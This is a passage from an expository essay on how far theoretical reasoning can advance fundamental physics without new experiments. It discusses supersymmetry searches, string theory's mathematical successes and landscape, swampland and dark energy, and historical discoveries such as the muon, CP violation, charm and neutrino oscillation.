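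The predicted proton lifetime was short enough to test. A detector in an Ohio salt mine monitored the central 3,300 tonnes of its water, where more than a hundred protons a year should have decayed if the lifetime was 10³¹ years. By 1983 its results had ruled out the simplest form of the theory. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the limit for the main predicted decay to more than 2 × 10³⁴ years. More complicated theories of the same type allow longer lifetimes and have not been ruled out. Two of the early detectors also recorded neutrinos from an exploding star in 1987, which they had not been designed to do.

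Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by half a unit, has been harder to test. Physicists began to develop it in the 1970s and came to see several advantages. It could explain why the Higgs particle is so light compared with the Planck scale, it makes the strengths of the three forces meet more exactly at high energy, and its lightest partner could account for the unseen matter in galaxies. The explanation for the Higgs particle's lightness works best if the partners weigh no more than about 1,000 GeV, so many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find them.

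Physicists reported no partner particles in the data the Large Hadron Collider had collected up to 2025. In simple versions of supersymmetry, the searches exclude partners of the gluon, which carries the strong force, with masses up to about 2,300 GeV, and partners of the top quark up to about 1,300 GeV, though the top-quark limits are weaker in some special cases. CERN planned to end the collider's third run in the summer of 2026 and restart in 2030 with a more intense beam. This will produce many more collisions but at only slightly higher energy, so it will extend the search but not change it greatly.

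These results do not refute supersymmetry, because the masses of the partners are free parameters. How much they count against it depends on where a physicist expected to find the partners. Suppose one physicist gave the theory a 50 per cent chance and thought that, if it was true, the collider had a 90 per cent chance of finding a partner by now. Bayes' rule reduces her 50 per cent to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9 per cent

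A physicist who thought superpartners could have any mass between 100 GeV and the Planck scale, with each tenfold range equally likely, would have given the collider only about an 8 per cent chance of finding them. After it found none, he would still put the probability of supersymmetry at 48 per cent, because his version of the theory predicted very little about what the collider would find.

### How much can case histories show?

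Dirac predicted a new kind of particle from mathematics and the data of his day, which is enough to show that such predictions are possible. Nordström's theory of gravity was consistent and beautiful but wrong, so those qualities don't guarantee that a theory is true. However, we can't estimate from any collection of such cases how likely the next prediction is to come true, because the cases people retell aren't a random sample.

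Textbooks explain Dirac's equation because students need it, but have no reason to cover Eddington's table. Theories that physicists tried for a month and never published have left almost no trace. Einstein's notebook is unusual in preserving so many false starts, and he would almost certainly have thrown away the Mercury calculations if Besso had not kept them. The successes also become neater in the retelling. In *How Einstein Did Not Discover*, Norton attributes Einstein's discoveries to long, mostly mundane investigations and thinks we prefer to look for a simple trick behind them.

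A proper estimate of how often such predictions succeed would need a list compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. Nobody seems to have made a systematic count like this for fundamental physics. It would be difficult because many predictions come in dozens of versions and take so long to confirm. Experiments detected the neutrino 26 years after it was predicted, the Higgs particle after 48 years, and gravitational waves directly after 99. A historian counting in 1950 would have had to list Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves as unconfirmed.

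Theoretical ideas that failed are only partly recorded. In December 2015 both main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider reported a slight excess of pairs of photons, which might have come from a new particle of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on what it could be before more data showed, in August 2016, that the excess was a statistical fluctuation. Bets also provide a record, because people have to state the terms in advance. In Copenhagen in 2000, a group of physicists bet on whether experiments would find supersymmetric partners of known particles, and in 2016 those who had said yes paid the winners in cognac. These examples are not a fair sample of theoretical physics, but they show how many reasonable ideas can fail without becoming famous.

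Several of the successes removed a contradiction between things that physicists already had good reason to believe. Dirac reconciled quantum mechanics with relativity, and Pauli reconciled beta decay with the conservation of energy. Two of the failures, Eddington's derivation of the fine-structure constant and the unification of three forces in SU(5), resolved no such contradiction. This difference may help explain the outcomes, since a contradiction between well-tested theories carries information from all the experiments behind them.

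But the rule is easier to apply in hindsight. Le Verrier was also responding to a real conflict between theory and observation when he proposed Vulcan. Nordström's theory resolved the contradiction between gravity and special relativity that Einstein was also working on, and in 1913 it was more logically coherent than Einstein's.

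## String theory as a test of mathematics without experiment

Physicists have worked on string theory for more than forty years with almost no new data from the energies it describes. This makes it the longest trial of what very capable theorists can do without experiments. The trial has no control group, so we can't say what the same people would have found with better data. But mathematicians can check its mathematical results, and anyone can check whether any of its predictions about nature have been confirmed.

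### A failed theory of the strong force

According to string theory, every particle is a tiny vibrating string, and different vibrations look to us like different particles. The idea grew out of experimental data. The philosopher of physics Rickles (2010) recounts in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* that the accelerators of the 1950s produced far more kinds of particle than theorists could explain, some with spins that seemed too high for quantum field theory. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found a formula for particle collisions that fitted the general pattern, and others soon realised that it described strings. But the theory needed extra dimensions of space, and it contained a massless spin-2 particle that did not belong in a theory of the strong force.

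In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed that this unwanted particle was the graviton. They made the strings about 10²⁰ times shorter and turned a failed theory of the strong force into a quantum theory of gravity. Tamiaki Yoneya had already shown that one version of the theory reduces to general relativity at low energies. That is impressive, since nobody had built gravity into the theory. But physicists already knew about gravity, so its appearance could not count as a new prediction.

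The versions of the theory that include matter need ten dimensions. We see four, so the other six have to curl up into a space too small to notice, usually a Calabi–Yau space. The shape of this space determines which particles and forces we observe.

Theorists usually put the energy needed to detect the length of strings at around 10¹⁸ GeV. A ring like the Large Hadron Collider, with magnets of the same strength, would have to be about 200 light years around to reach that energy. At the energies of the existing collider, decoupling shrinks the expected effects to around one part in 10²⁸. Some versions of the theory have much longer strings, and the collider has excluded the simplest of these for string scales up to about 8,000 GeV, but this result doesn't constrain the usual version.

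### Counting curves on the quintic

String theory's best-known success in mathematics concerns a Calabi–Yau space called the quintic threefold. It consists of the solutions to an equation of degree five, such as

*x*₁⁵ + *x*₂⁵ + *x*₃⁵ + *x*₄⁵ + *x*₅⁵ = 0

where the *x*s are complex numbers and solutions that differ only by an overall factor count as one point. Mathematicians wanted to know how many rational curves a typical space of this kind contains. A rational curve is one that polynomials in a single parameter can trace out, and its degree is the highest power they need. Curves of degree one are lines, and mathematicians had known since the nineteenth century that there are 2,875 of them. In the 1980s Sheldon Katz found that there are 609,250 curves of degree two. Degree three was much harder.

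Physicists took up the problem because strings can wrap around these curves, which affects how strongly particles interact. They had also noticed that Calabi–Yau spaces come in pairs that give the same physics. The quintic has one parameter for its size and 101 for its shape, and these numbers are swapped in its partner, the mirror. A quantity that depends on every curve in the quintic should therefore equal one that depends only on the shape of the mirror, and the second can be found by solving a differential equation.

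In 1991 Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes did this calculation. The American mathematician Morrison, in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, gives the start of their answer as

5 + 2,875*q* + 4,876,875*q*² + …

where *q* is a variable that keeps track of the degree. The physicists proposed that if there are *n*ₖ curves of degree *k*, they contribute

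*n*ₖ*k*³*q*ᵏ/(1 − *q*ᵏ)

to the sum. The coefficient of *q* is then *n*₁, which gives the right number of lines. The coefficient of *q*² is 8*n*₂ + *n*₁, so

*n*₂ = (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250

which is Katz's number. The next coefficient is 8,564,575,000. It equals 27*n*₃ + *n*₁, so *n*₃ is 317,206,375.

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had meanwhile used a computer to calculate *n*₃ directly and got 2,682,549,425. They then found an error in their program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number. Morrison's guide reflects this episode in a sentence about difficulties with *n*₃, which is followed by "Not any more!!"

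The physicists had good reason to trust their formula even before this. Dividing the coefficients by 8, 27, 64 and so on should usually have left fractions, but they kept getting whole numbers. If the coefficients had been random integers, the divisions by 8, 27 and 64 would all have come out whole only about once in 14,000 tries.

The physicists did not have a proof. *Moduli, Motives, Mirrors* (2000) reports that when they published, mathematicians had not yet properly defined the numbers on the curve-counting side. Alexander Givental proved the physicists' statement in 1996, according to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024). Mathematical power was enough to settle this question because the equation of the quintic already determines the answer, so when the two groups disagreed, someone could recheck a program.

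Rickles argues that such successes also support string theory as physics, because it would be surprising if a framework built on physical principles kept producing correct and unexpected mathematics while having nothing to do with nature. He admits that the objections are serious and that answering them requires large philosophical concessions. The early history of knot theory poses a difficulty for this argument. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, which led Peter Guthrie Tait to make the first tables of knots. The tables were useful mathematics even though atoms are not vortices. Mirror symmetry would likewise remain true if experiments showed that strings do not exist.

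### Black holes and a very thin liquid

String theory has also solved a problem about gravity, at least for some imaginary black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole should have an entropy of

*S* = *k*_B*A*/4ℓ²

where *A* is the area of its surface, ℓ is the Planck length (about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. Entropy normally measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside, but general relativity gives a black hole no microscopic parts to arrange.

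In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the arrangements for a special kind of black hole in five dimensions. They built it from branes, which are surfaces on which strings can end. In a standard version of the calculation there are *Q*₁ branes of one kind, *Q*₅ of another and *n* units of momentum. The momentum can be divided among the vibrations of the branes in roughly

exp(2π√(*Q*₁*Q*₅*n*))

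ways. With 10 branes of each kind and 10,000 units of momentum, this is about 10²⁷²⁹. The logarithm of the number is the entropy, and it agrees with the surface area of a black hole with the same charges, including the factor of one quarter. Loop quantum gravity, a rival theory in which space itself comes in discrete pieces, also gets an entropy proportional to area, but in the usual calculation theorists choose the value of a free parameter to get the quarter.

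The calculation works because supersymmetry keeps the count the same when gravity is made stronger and the branes become a black hole. Astronomers know of no black hole like this. More mathematics could extend the count to ordinary black holes, and theorists have made some progress. Data are unlikely to help, since no one has directly tested even Bekenstein and Hawking's formula. A black hole with the Sun's mass should have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, far colder than the radiation that fills space.

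In 1997, work on these black holes led Juan Maldacena to conjecture that certain theories with gravity are exactly equivalent to theories without gravity in one dimension fewer. This is called the gauge/gravity correspondence. When the particles in the theory without gravity interact so strongly that ordinary methods fail, the gravitational description becomes simple, so physicists can answer a question about a hot liquid by studying a black hole.

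One such question is how easily the liquid flows. Its viscosity η corresponds to how well the black hole absorbs slow gravitational waves, which depends on the area of its surface. Its entropy density *s* depends on the same area. If *a* is the area per unit volume of liquid and *G* is Newton's constant, then in units where ħ and *k*_B equal 1

η/*s* = (*a*/16π*G*) / (*a*/4*G*) = 1/4π ≈ 0.08

For water at room temperature, the ratio is nearly 400 times as large. Collisions of heavy nuclei in New York and at CERN briefly produce a plasma of quarks and gluons at trillions of degrees. In 2019, Jonah Bernhard, Scott Moreland and Steffen Bass fitted a detailed model to measurements of the debris from such collisions and estimated the plasma's lowest ratio at about 0.085 ± 0.025.

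The agreement is striking, but the calculation is for a supersymmetric relative of the strong force with a very large number of colours, and the real force has three. Theorists had conjectured that no liquid could have a ratio below 1/4π, but others later found theories in which it is lower. Rickles adds that the correspondence relies on features more general than string theory, so he thinks the results could at most weakly confirm string theory. The plasma already has an accepted theory, and physicists use strings here as a way of calculating. With better collision data and better calculations from the accepted theory, we could learn how good an approximation 1/4π is, but not whether electrons are strings.

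None of these results is a confirmed prediction about nature that only string theory makes. Rickles, who defends the theory's credibility, says that it has no novel experimental success. Finding supersymmetry could have been encouraging, but searches have not found it.

### Too many solutions

In the 1980s many string theorists hoped that the theory would have only one or a few solutions, which would determine the electron's mass and the other free parameters. Instead, they found a huge number of solutions, which they call the landscape.

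Most of these solutions come from fluxes. A flux resembles a magnetic field threaded through a hole in the curled-up space, and it comes in whole units. If a space had 500 holes and each could carry any of ten amounts, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, which is also the usual estimate for one version of string theory. *The F-theory geometry with most flux vacua* (Taylor and Wang, 2015) considers a more general version and finds a single space that may have 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰ solutions. That estimate counts the ways to distribute about 75,000 units of flux over some 1.8 million holes.

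These numbers are very rough. Taylor and Wang got 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰ under a different assumption about which fluxes are allowed. The count also doesn't show that any of the solutions resembles our world. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) points out that none of the 10⁵⁰⁰ includes the Standard Model, because the estimate counts fluxes and leaves out the structures that would produce matter.

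As a rough calculation, suppose physicists knew all 26 parameters of the Standard Model to five figures, and string theory's solutions were spread evenly over the possible values. One solution in 10¹³⁰ would match the parameters. If one in 10¹²⁰ of those also had a cosmological constant as small as ours, 10²⁵⁰ of 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions would match both. These solutions would all fit everything physicists have measured but could differ in what they predict at higher energies, so the data would leave the choice of solution underdetermined even within a single theory.

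Nobody rejects Newton's law for failing to predict the number of planets, though it too allows endless solar systems. Astronomers can see many solar systems, and they tested the law in one without knowing how common it was. A string theorist, by contrast, needs either a prediction shared by nearly all the solutions or some way of working out which solution is ours. Taylor and Wang think such a shared prediction might exist. They estimate that one space has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ solutions for every one from all the other spaces combined. If every solution were equally likely, we should expect to live in that space, with around 30 kinds of hidden matter that barely interact with ours. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to calculate how common the different solutions are.

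Some of this difficulty is computational. *Les Houches Lectures on Constructing String Vacua* (2008) estimates that writing down one typical solution in full would mean choosing about 20,000 fluxes and then searching a space of 3,000 dimensions, and calls the task "hopeless". Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas argued in 2006 that even in a simplified landscape, finding a solution with a small enough cosmological constant belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. A superintelligence might find shortcuts, but if it found many solutions that matched our world, it would still need new data to choose between them.

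### Computing the quark masses

Physicists can now sometimes calculate the masses of the quarks for a particular solution of string theory. This requires the exact geometry of the curled-up space, for which there is no formula, so they train neural networks to approximate it. *Computation of Quark Masses from String Theory* (Constantin, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2024) did this for one family of spaces. Each calculation took about half a day on an ordinary processor, with an estimated error of under 10 per cent.

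In the first models the masses were badly wrong. The up quark had no mass, and the top quark was at most two or three times as heavy as the charm quark. At the very high energy where the comparison is made, the ratio should be between 200 and 350. Chervonyi, Ruehle and Tomasev (2026), in *From Top to Bottom*, worked out why, using Google DeepMind's Gemini models in both the mathematics and the programming. They then searched databases of more than 65,000 models for one in which the up, charm and top quarks could all have mass without quantum corrections. Exactly one passed all their tests. At the best point they found, it gives these values:

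| Quark | Calculated mass | Measured mass |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 170.9 GeV | 172.6 GeV |
| Bottom | 4.56 GeV | 4.18 GeV |
| Charm | 1.30 GeV | 1.27 GeV |
| Strange | 0 | 0.094 GeV |
| Down | 0 | 0.0047 GeV |
| Up | 0.0025 GeV | 0.0022 GeV |

The calculation also gives roughly the right values for three numbers that describe how the weak force mixes the quarks. But the agreement is a fit, because the team searched a 14-dimensional set of shapes for points that gave realistic masses. They also chose how several Higgs fields combine, and assumed supersymmetric partners at about 3,000 GeV. With that much freedom, matching four masses and three mixing numbers is weak evidence that the model is true. The result does show that string theory can produce masses spread over five orders of magnitude, which was in doubt for models of this kind.

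The program that searched for good shapes began to exploit errors in the numerical integration, and some promising results disappeared when the team solved the equations properly. They had to develop an exact algebraic method for part of the calculation.

More mathematics could help a great deal here. In a complete solution, fluxes and other effects push the space towards a particular shape, so physicists cannot simply choose one. Chervonyi and colleagues have not worked out whether those effects would lead to the shape they picked. If somebody could do this calculation for many models, physicists could test each one against quark masses measured long ago. Most models would presumably fail. A better reasoner could therefore get more out of old data, as Yudkowsky expects, although, given the landscape, too many models might survive.

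### Deriving strings from assumptions

Other theorists have tried to show that some theory of strings is unavoidable. Success would extend the argument that derives general relativity from a massless spin-2 particle. They use a method called the bootstrap, which starts from general principles and looks for every scattering amplitude that satisfies them. String theory itself grew out of an earlier bootstrap programme, which produced Veneziano's formula, as the *Snowmass White Paper* (2022) notes.

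In convenient units, Veneziano's amplitude is

*A*(*s*, *t*) = Γ(−*s*)Γ(−*t*)/Γ(−*s* − *t*)

where *s* measures the energy of the collision, *t* measures how much momentum the particles exchange, and Γ is a function that extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The formula describes an infinite series of particles, but at special values of *t* most of their contributions cancel. At *t* = −1 the amplitude is just −1/*s*, and at *t* = −2 it is −1/[*s*(1 − *s*)], which falls off as 1/*s*² at high energy. Each further step makes it fall faster. No quantum theory of point particles can do this, and it is the reason strings avoid the infinities that spoil other quantum theories of gravity.

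Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024), in *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*, began with an amplitude whose particle masses were unknown. They assumed that it stays the same when *s* and *t* swap places, that every particle has finite spin, and that the amplitude vanishes at high energy. They also assumed that the contributions cancel at an infinite series of unspecified values of *t*. These assumptions allow a family of solutions with three adjustable parameters, even though the first *n* levels of particles give about *n*² equations for only 3*n* unknowns, which would normally have no solution. The requirement that probabilities be positive fixes one parameter. The other two must be zero if the amplitude is to fall faster than any power of the energy. Only Veneziano's amplitude remains, and its particle masses are a result of the calculation.

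The result is beautiful, but the assumption about cancellation came from Veneziano's amplitude itself, as Cheung and colleagues openly say. Someone who had never heard of strings would have had little reason to try it. The calculation also covers only the simplest approximation, without quantum corrections, and leaves out gravity. Cheung and colleagues have since written about the corresponding amplitude for gravitons in a paper cited by *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026), and related work has continued through 2026.

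More mathematical power could replace the cancellation assumption with a more natural one, or find other amplitudes that satisfy the remaining assumptions. But it could not show that nature obeys the assumption about high energies. Einstein's theory follows from principles that physicists have tested thoroughly at the energies where they use the theory. Nobody has observed how amplitudes behave near the Planck scale, so experiment cannot support this argument for string theory in the same way.

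### The swampland and dark energy

In 2005 Vafa suggested another way to get predictions out of string theory, by asking what it forbids. Some theories look consistent at low energies but may have no consistent extension that includes quantum gravity. Vafa called these theories the swampland. If string theory placed our best theory of the universe in the swampland, at least one of the two would have to be revised.

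The most contentious proposal, from 2018, concerns dark energy, the cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. Let *V* be the energy density of empty space, which may depend on the value of some field, and let *V*′ be its slope as the field changes. The conjecture is that wherever *V* is positive,

|*V*′| ≥ *cV*/*M*

where *M* is a version of the Planck mass and *c* is a number not far from 1. A cosmological constant has a positive *V* and a slope of zero, so the conjecture forbids it. That would rule out the standard model of cosmology, known as ΛCDM. One section of a recent review, *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), describes ΛCDM as "Banished to the Swampland".

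DESI is an instrument on a telescope in Arizona that maps the positions of millions of galaxies. In March 2025 its team reported that dark energy seems to have weakened over time. When they combined their map with data on the radiation left over from the Big Bang and on exploding stars, the results favored changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the set of exploding stars they used. Particle physicists normally require five. Astronomers have since recalibrated the set that gave the highest figure, lowering it to about 3.2.

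This matches the conjecture in outline but less well in detail. In a simple model, *V* shrinks as the field φ grows, in proportion to exp(−λφ/*M*), and the conjecture requires λ to be at least *c*. A popular version sets this minimum at √2, or about 1.4, for the best-understood regions of the landscape, but fits to the recent data tend to favour values below 1. In DESI's best fit, dark energy also once grew denser as the universe expanded, which cannot happen with a single ordinary field. *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) cites attempts to deal with both problems.

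Whether string theory forbids a positive cosmological constant, as the conjecture claims, is a mathematical question. In 2003 four physicists outlined a way to build solutions that have one, and experts still disagree over whether every step works. One complete example would refute the conjecture, and a superintelligence could look for it without new experimental data. Finding out whether dark energy is changing, however, requires telescope observations. If it is changing, string theory would gain only a little support, because many theories without strings allow that too. If it isn't, and somebody had proved the conjecture, string theory would be in serious trouble, so an observation at very low energies could in principle count against it.

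### Can a theory earn trust without tests?

String theory's critics disagree about what went wrong. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), Lee Smolin argued that it had taken too many jobs and too much talent away from other approaches to quantum gravity. Peter Woit complained in *Not Even Wrong*, published the same year, that the theory made no definite predictions and so could not be shown to be wrong. Sabine Hossenfelder's *Lost in Math* (2018) blamed a wider habit of judging theories by their beauty. George Ellis and Joseph Silk wrote in *Nature* in 2014 that physicists should be able to say what evidence would persuade them to give a theory up.

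Ellis and Silk were partly responding to the philosopher Richard Dawid, who had argued in 2013 that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before testing it. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) sets out his three arguments. The first two are that a theory is more likely to be true if nobody can find an alternative, and if it unexpectedly explains something it was not designed to explain. The third is that both of these arguments are stronger if theories with similar support in the same field have later passed experimental tests. Dawid thinks all three support string theory.

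The historical argument looks weak for gravity. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein had competitors and checked his equations against Mercury's orbit while he was developing them. General relativity is therefore a poor example of a theory that physicists trusted for lack of alternatives and tested later. The Higgs particle is a better example for Dawid, though theorists had alternatives to it.

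Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, goes further. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he says that string theory does have alternatives, and that any theory has no alternatives if one makes the right assumptions. He thinks people pile up arguments for what they already believe, so only experiments should count as confirmation. He has a stake in the question, as do most people qualified to judge it. His standard seems too strict, though. By Bayes' rule, anything that is more likely if a theory is true than if it is false should raise the theory's probability, and that could include a failed search for alternatives.

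In 2015 Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, used such reasoning to estimate a 94 per cent probability that there are many universes with different laws, as the landscape suggests. He started at 50 per cent and halved the remaining doubt three times, once because the cosmological constant isn't enormous, once because it isn't zero, and once because string theory, which he considered the outstanding candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, most likely predicts many universes. Going from 50 to 94 per cent multiplies the odds by about 15, so a physicist who started at 1 per cent and gave the evidence the same weight would end up at only about 13 per cent. More broadly, Polchinski argued that the Planck scale is so far beyond the reach of experiment that physicists must either use this kind of evidence or give up on the question.

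A failed search for alternatives is stronger evidence when the searchers are good at finding them. Suppose a physicist gives a 20 per cent chance to there being very few consistent theories of quantum gravity. If there are few, she expects an 80 per cent chance that theorists would have found no rival to string theory by now. If there are many but they are hard to find, that chance might also be 80 per cent, and the failure to find a rival would leave her estimate at 20 per cent. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes Dawid's reply to doubts about such numbers, that a successful research field makes the necessary priors plausible. This reply is hard to assess for string theory because the field's successes have been mathematical.

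A superintelligence could change the second number. If it would almost certainly find rivals where they existed, and had only a 5 per cent chance of missing them all, then its failure would raise the physicist's 20 per cent to

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 80 per cent

She would then have good reason, without any new experiment, to think that few consistent theories exist. But she would still have to find out which of string theory's solutions, if any, describes the world she lives in.

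## Discoveries that experiment made first

String theorists have had hardly any experimental surprises to work with, whereas particle physicists in the mid-twentieth century had many. In 1955 the American physicist Willis Lamb repeated a joke that finding a new particle used to earn a Nobel Prize but now should bring a $10,000 fine.

Almost any discovery looks foreseeable in hindsight, so it helps to ask what a perfect reasoner could have inferred from what was known the year before. Sometimes the accepted theory already implied the result, which anyone can check by redoing the calculation from the old equations without later knowledge. Sometimes the theory left the matter open but older data favoured the right answer, which one can check by calculating how likely those data were under each hypothesis. If neither is true, the discovery required new observations.

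### The muon

In 1935 the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa proposed that an unknown particle carries the force that holds the nucleus together. A carrier of mass *m* gives a force with a range of about ħ/*mc*, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Nuclear forces reach about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, so

*mc*² ≈ ħ*c*/(2 × 10⁻¹⁵ m) ≈ 0.1 GeV

which is about 200 times the mass of the electron. The following year Carl Anderson, who had found the positron, and Seth Neddermeyer found charged particles in cosmic rays that seemed to be heavier than electrons and lighter than protons. Later measurements gave a mass of 207 electrons. Most physicists thought they had Yukawa's particle.

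Physicists at first mistook the particle now called the muon for the one Hideki Yukawa had predicted as the carrier of the strong force. A particle that carries the strong force must also feel it, so a negatively charged one that comes to rest in matter should be absorbed by a nucleus almost at once. In Rome in the 1940s, Marcello Conversi, Ettore Pancini and Oreste Piccioni used magnetised iron to separate the negative particles from the positive ones, and stopped them in different materials. In iron the negative ones vanished, as expected, but in carbon many of them survived for around two millionths of a second and then decayed. Enrico Fermi and two colleagues calculated that the nuclei were taking about a trillion times too long to absorb them. In 1947 Cecil Powell's group in Bristol found the particle Yukawa had predicted, the pion. The muon is a heavier version of the electron, and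 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?" because no theory had called for it.

The theory of 1935 did not require the muon, a heavier version of the electron, and the Standard Model still gives no reason for having three families of particles. But about one muon a minute crosses every square centimetre at sea level, and physicists' instruments had been detecting them for years. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Walter Heitler worked out how quickly fast electrons lose energy in matter, and many cosmic-ray particles passed through far more lead than their formula allowed. Some physicists suspected that quantum theory failed at high energies. A better reasoner might have favoured a heavier particle about two years sooner, but it would still have needed the cosmic-ray records.

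### CP violation

Until 1956 nearly all physicists assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish between left and right. Experiments then showed that the weak force does. Theorists turned instead to a combined symmetry called CP, under which the laws stay the same if everything is reflected in a mirror and every particle is swapped with its antiparticle. Most expected this symmetry to be exact.

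Physicists could test CP symmetry with neutral kaons, which are unstable particles with a short-lived and a long-lived form. If the symmetry is exact, the long-lived form can never decay into two pions. In 1964, James Cronin, Val Fitch and two colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory observed a kaon beam at a point where the short-lived kaons had decayed. They found about 45 decays into two pions among about 22,700 decays, or roughly one in 500.

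An explanation came in 1973 from Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa in Japan. The weak force turns quarks of one type into another, and the strengths of these changes form a table of complex numbers. A complex number has a size and an angle, and an angle that appears in the physics can make particles and antiparticles behave differently. Most of the angles in the table have no physical effect, because one can remove them by redefining the quarks. With *n* families, the number left over is

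(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2

With two families of quarks, the theory has no phase that can produce CP violation, and with three it has one. Kobayashi and Maskawa therefore suggested a third family when experimenters had found only three quarks, too few to complete the second. The philosopher of science Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, treats the episode as a chain in which a surprising observation led to a theory, which led to further predictions. Experimenters found the third family's two quarks in 1977 and 1995, and in 2001 they measured the predicted CP violation in heavier particles.

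Theorists had some reason to suspect the result of 1964 before the experiment. They had proved that relativity and quantum mechanics require a larger symmetry, which combines CP with a reversal of time. They had no such proof for CP itself, so a careful reasoner would have considered its failure reasonably likely. Astronomers also knew well before 1964 that the universe contains a lot of matter and hardly any antimatter. In 1967 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov pointed out that an early universe with equal amounts of both could have ended up like this only if CP fails. But a reasoner could also have supposed that the universe simply began with more matter, and neither argument gives the figure of one in 500. The CP violation measured in quarks is far too weak to explain the excess.

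### The charm quark

The charm quark is a mixed case. In 1964 James Bjorken and Sheldon Glashow suggested a fourth quark, largely because physicists knew of four light particles unaffected by the strong force (the electron, the muon and two neutrinos) but only three quarks. Their argument rested on little more than a liking for symmetry. In 1970 Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani found a much better reason to propose one.

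A charged kaon decays into a muon and a neutrino more than 60 per cent of the time. A long-lived neutral kaon decays into two muons only about seven times in a billion, and experimenters already knew in 1970 that this decay was very rare. The theory with three quarks made it far too common. A fourth quark adds a contribution of the opposite sign, and what remains is roughly proportional to

(*m*_c² − *m*_u²)/*M*_W²

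where *m*_c and *m*_u are the masses of the charm and up quarks and *M*_W is the mass of the W particle. The rarer the decay, the lighter the charm quark has to be. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used another property of kaons to estimate its mass at about 1.5 GeV.

That November two teams, led by Samuel Ting at Brookhaven and Burton Richter in California, announced the same new particle. It consists of a charm quark and its antiquark and has a mass of 3.1 GeV, close to twice Gaillard and Lee's estimate for the charm quark. Neither team had been looking for charm. The particle lived about a thousand times longer than physicists expected for such a heavy particle, and theorists proposed several other explanations before settling on charm.

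Schindler lists the discovery that won Ting and Richter the 1976 Nobel Prize among those observed first and explained afterwards. That fairly describes what the two teams did, but it is misleading about what was possible, because three theorists had already inferred the charm quark from old data and two others had estimated its mass. A better reasoner would probably make such inferences more often and with more confidence, but inferring the charm quark still depended on years of kaon experiments.

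### Neutrinos that change type

From the late 1960s the American chemist Raymond Davis counted neutrinos from the Sun with about 600 tonnes of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine. About once every two days, a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into argon, and Davis had to find these argon atoms. He found about a third as many as the astrophysicist John Bahcall had calculated. Many physicists blamed Davis's chemistry or Bahcall's model of the Sun.

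There was another possibility. Neutrinos come in three types, and the fluid responded to only one of them. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist working in the Soviet Union, had suggested in 1957 that neutrinos might change identity as they travel. For two types that mix, the probability that a neutrino has changed is

*P* = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δ*m*² *L*/*E*)

Here θ measures how strongly the types mix, Δ*m*² is the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses, in electron volts squared, *L* is the distance in kilometres and *E* is the energy in GeV. If neutrinos have no mass, as in the original Standard Model, Δ*m*² is zero and they do not change type.

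In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande team reported clear evidence that neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel. Cosmic rays produce muon neutrinos throughout the atmosphere. Those from overhead travel about 15 km to the detector, while those from the other side of the world travel about 13,000 km through the Earth, which stops very few of them. If neutrinos did not change type, equal numbers should arrive from both directions. At energies above about 1 GeV, the team counted only 54 muon neutrinos from below for every 100 from above.

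The formula accounts for this. With the modern value of Δ*m*², about 0.0025, a 3 GeV neutrino is most likely to have changed after about 1,500 km. After 15 km the probability is below 0.1 per cent. After 13,000 km the neutrinos have gone through several cycles, and about half of them have changed if the mixing is as strong as possible. Theorists had mostly expected weak mixing, like that of the quarks, so its strength surprised even people who believed in the effect.

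Pontecorvo's idea was already a hypothesis long before 1998, but experimenters had to choose between it and its rivals and then measure θ and Δ*m*². Better calculation would have helped a great deal with the choice. Anyone who could have calculated the inside of the Sun with complete confidence around 1970 would have known that Davis's neutrinos were missing because of how neutrinos behave. In 2001 and 2002, a detector in Canada that could count all three types of neutrino showed that Bahcall's total had been about right.

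### The accelerating universe

Gravity pulls galaxies towards each other, so cosmologists expected the expansion of the universe to be slowing down. In the 1990s two teams set out to measure the slowdown, using a kind of exploding star whose true brightness they could work out. In 1998 both reported that the expansion is speeding up. One team found that the distant explosions were 10 to 15 per cent further away than they would be in a universe with little matter and no cosmological constant, and so about 20 per cent fainter.

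General relativity relates the slowing to what the universe contains:

*q* = Ω_m/2 − Ω_Λ

A positive *q* means the expansion is slowing. Ω_m and Ω_Λ are the densities of matter and of the cosmological constant, as fractions of the total density that would make space flat. A flat universe containing only matter has a *q* of 0.5. The measurements fit 0.3 for matter and 0.7 for the constant, which gives a *q* of −0.55.

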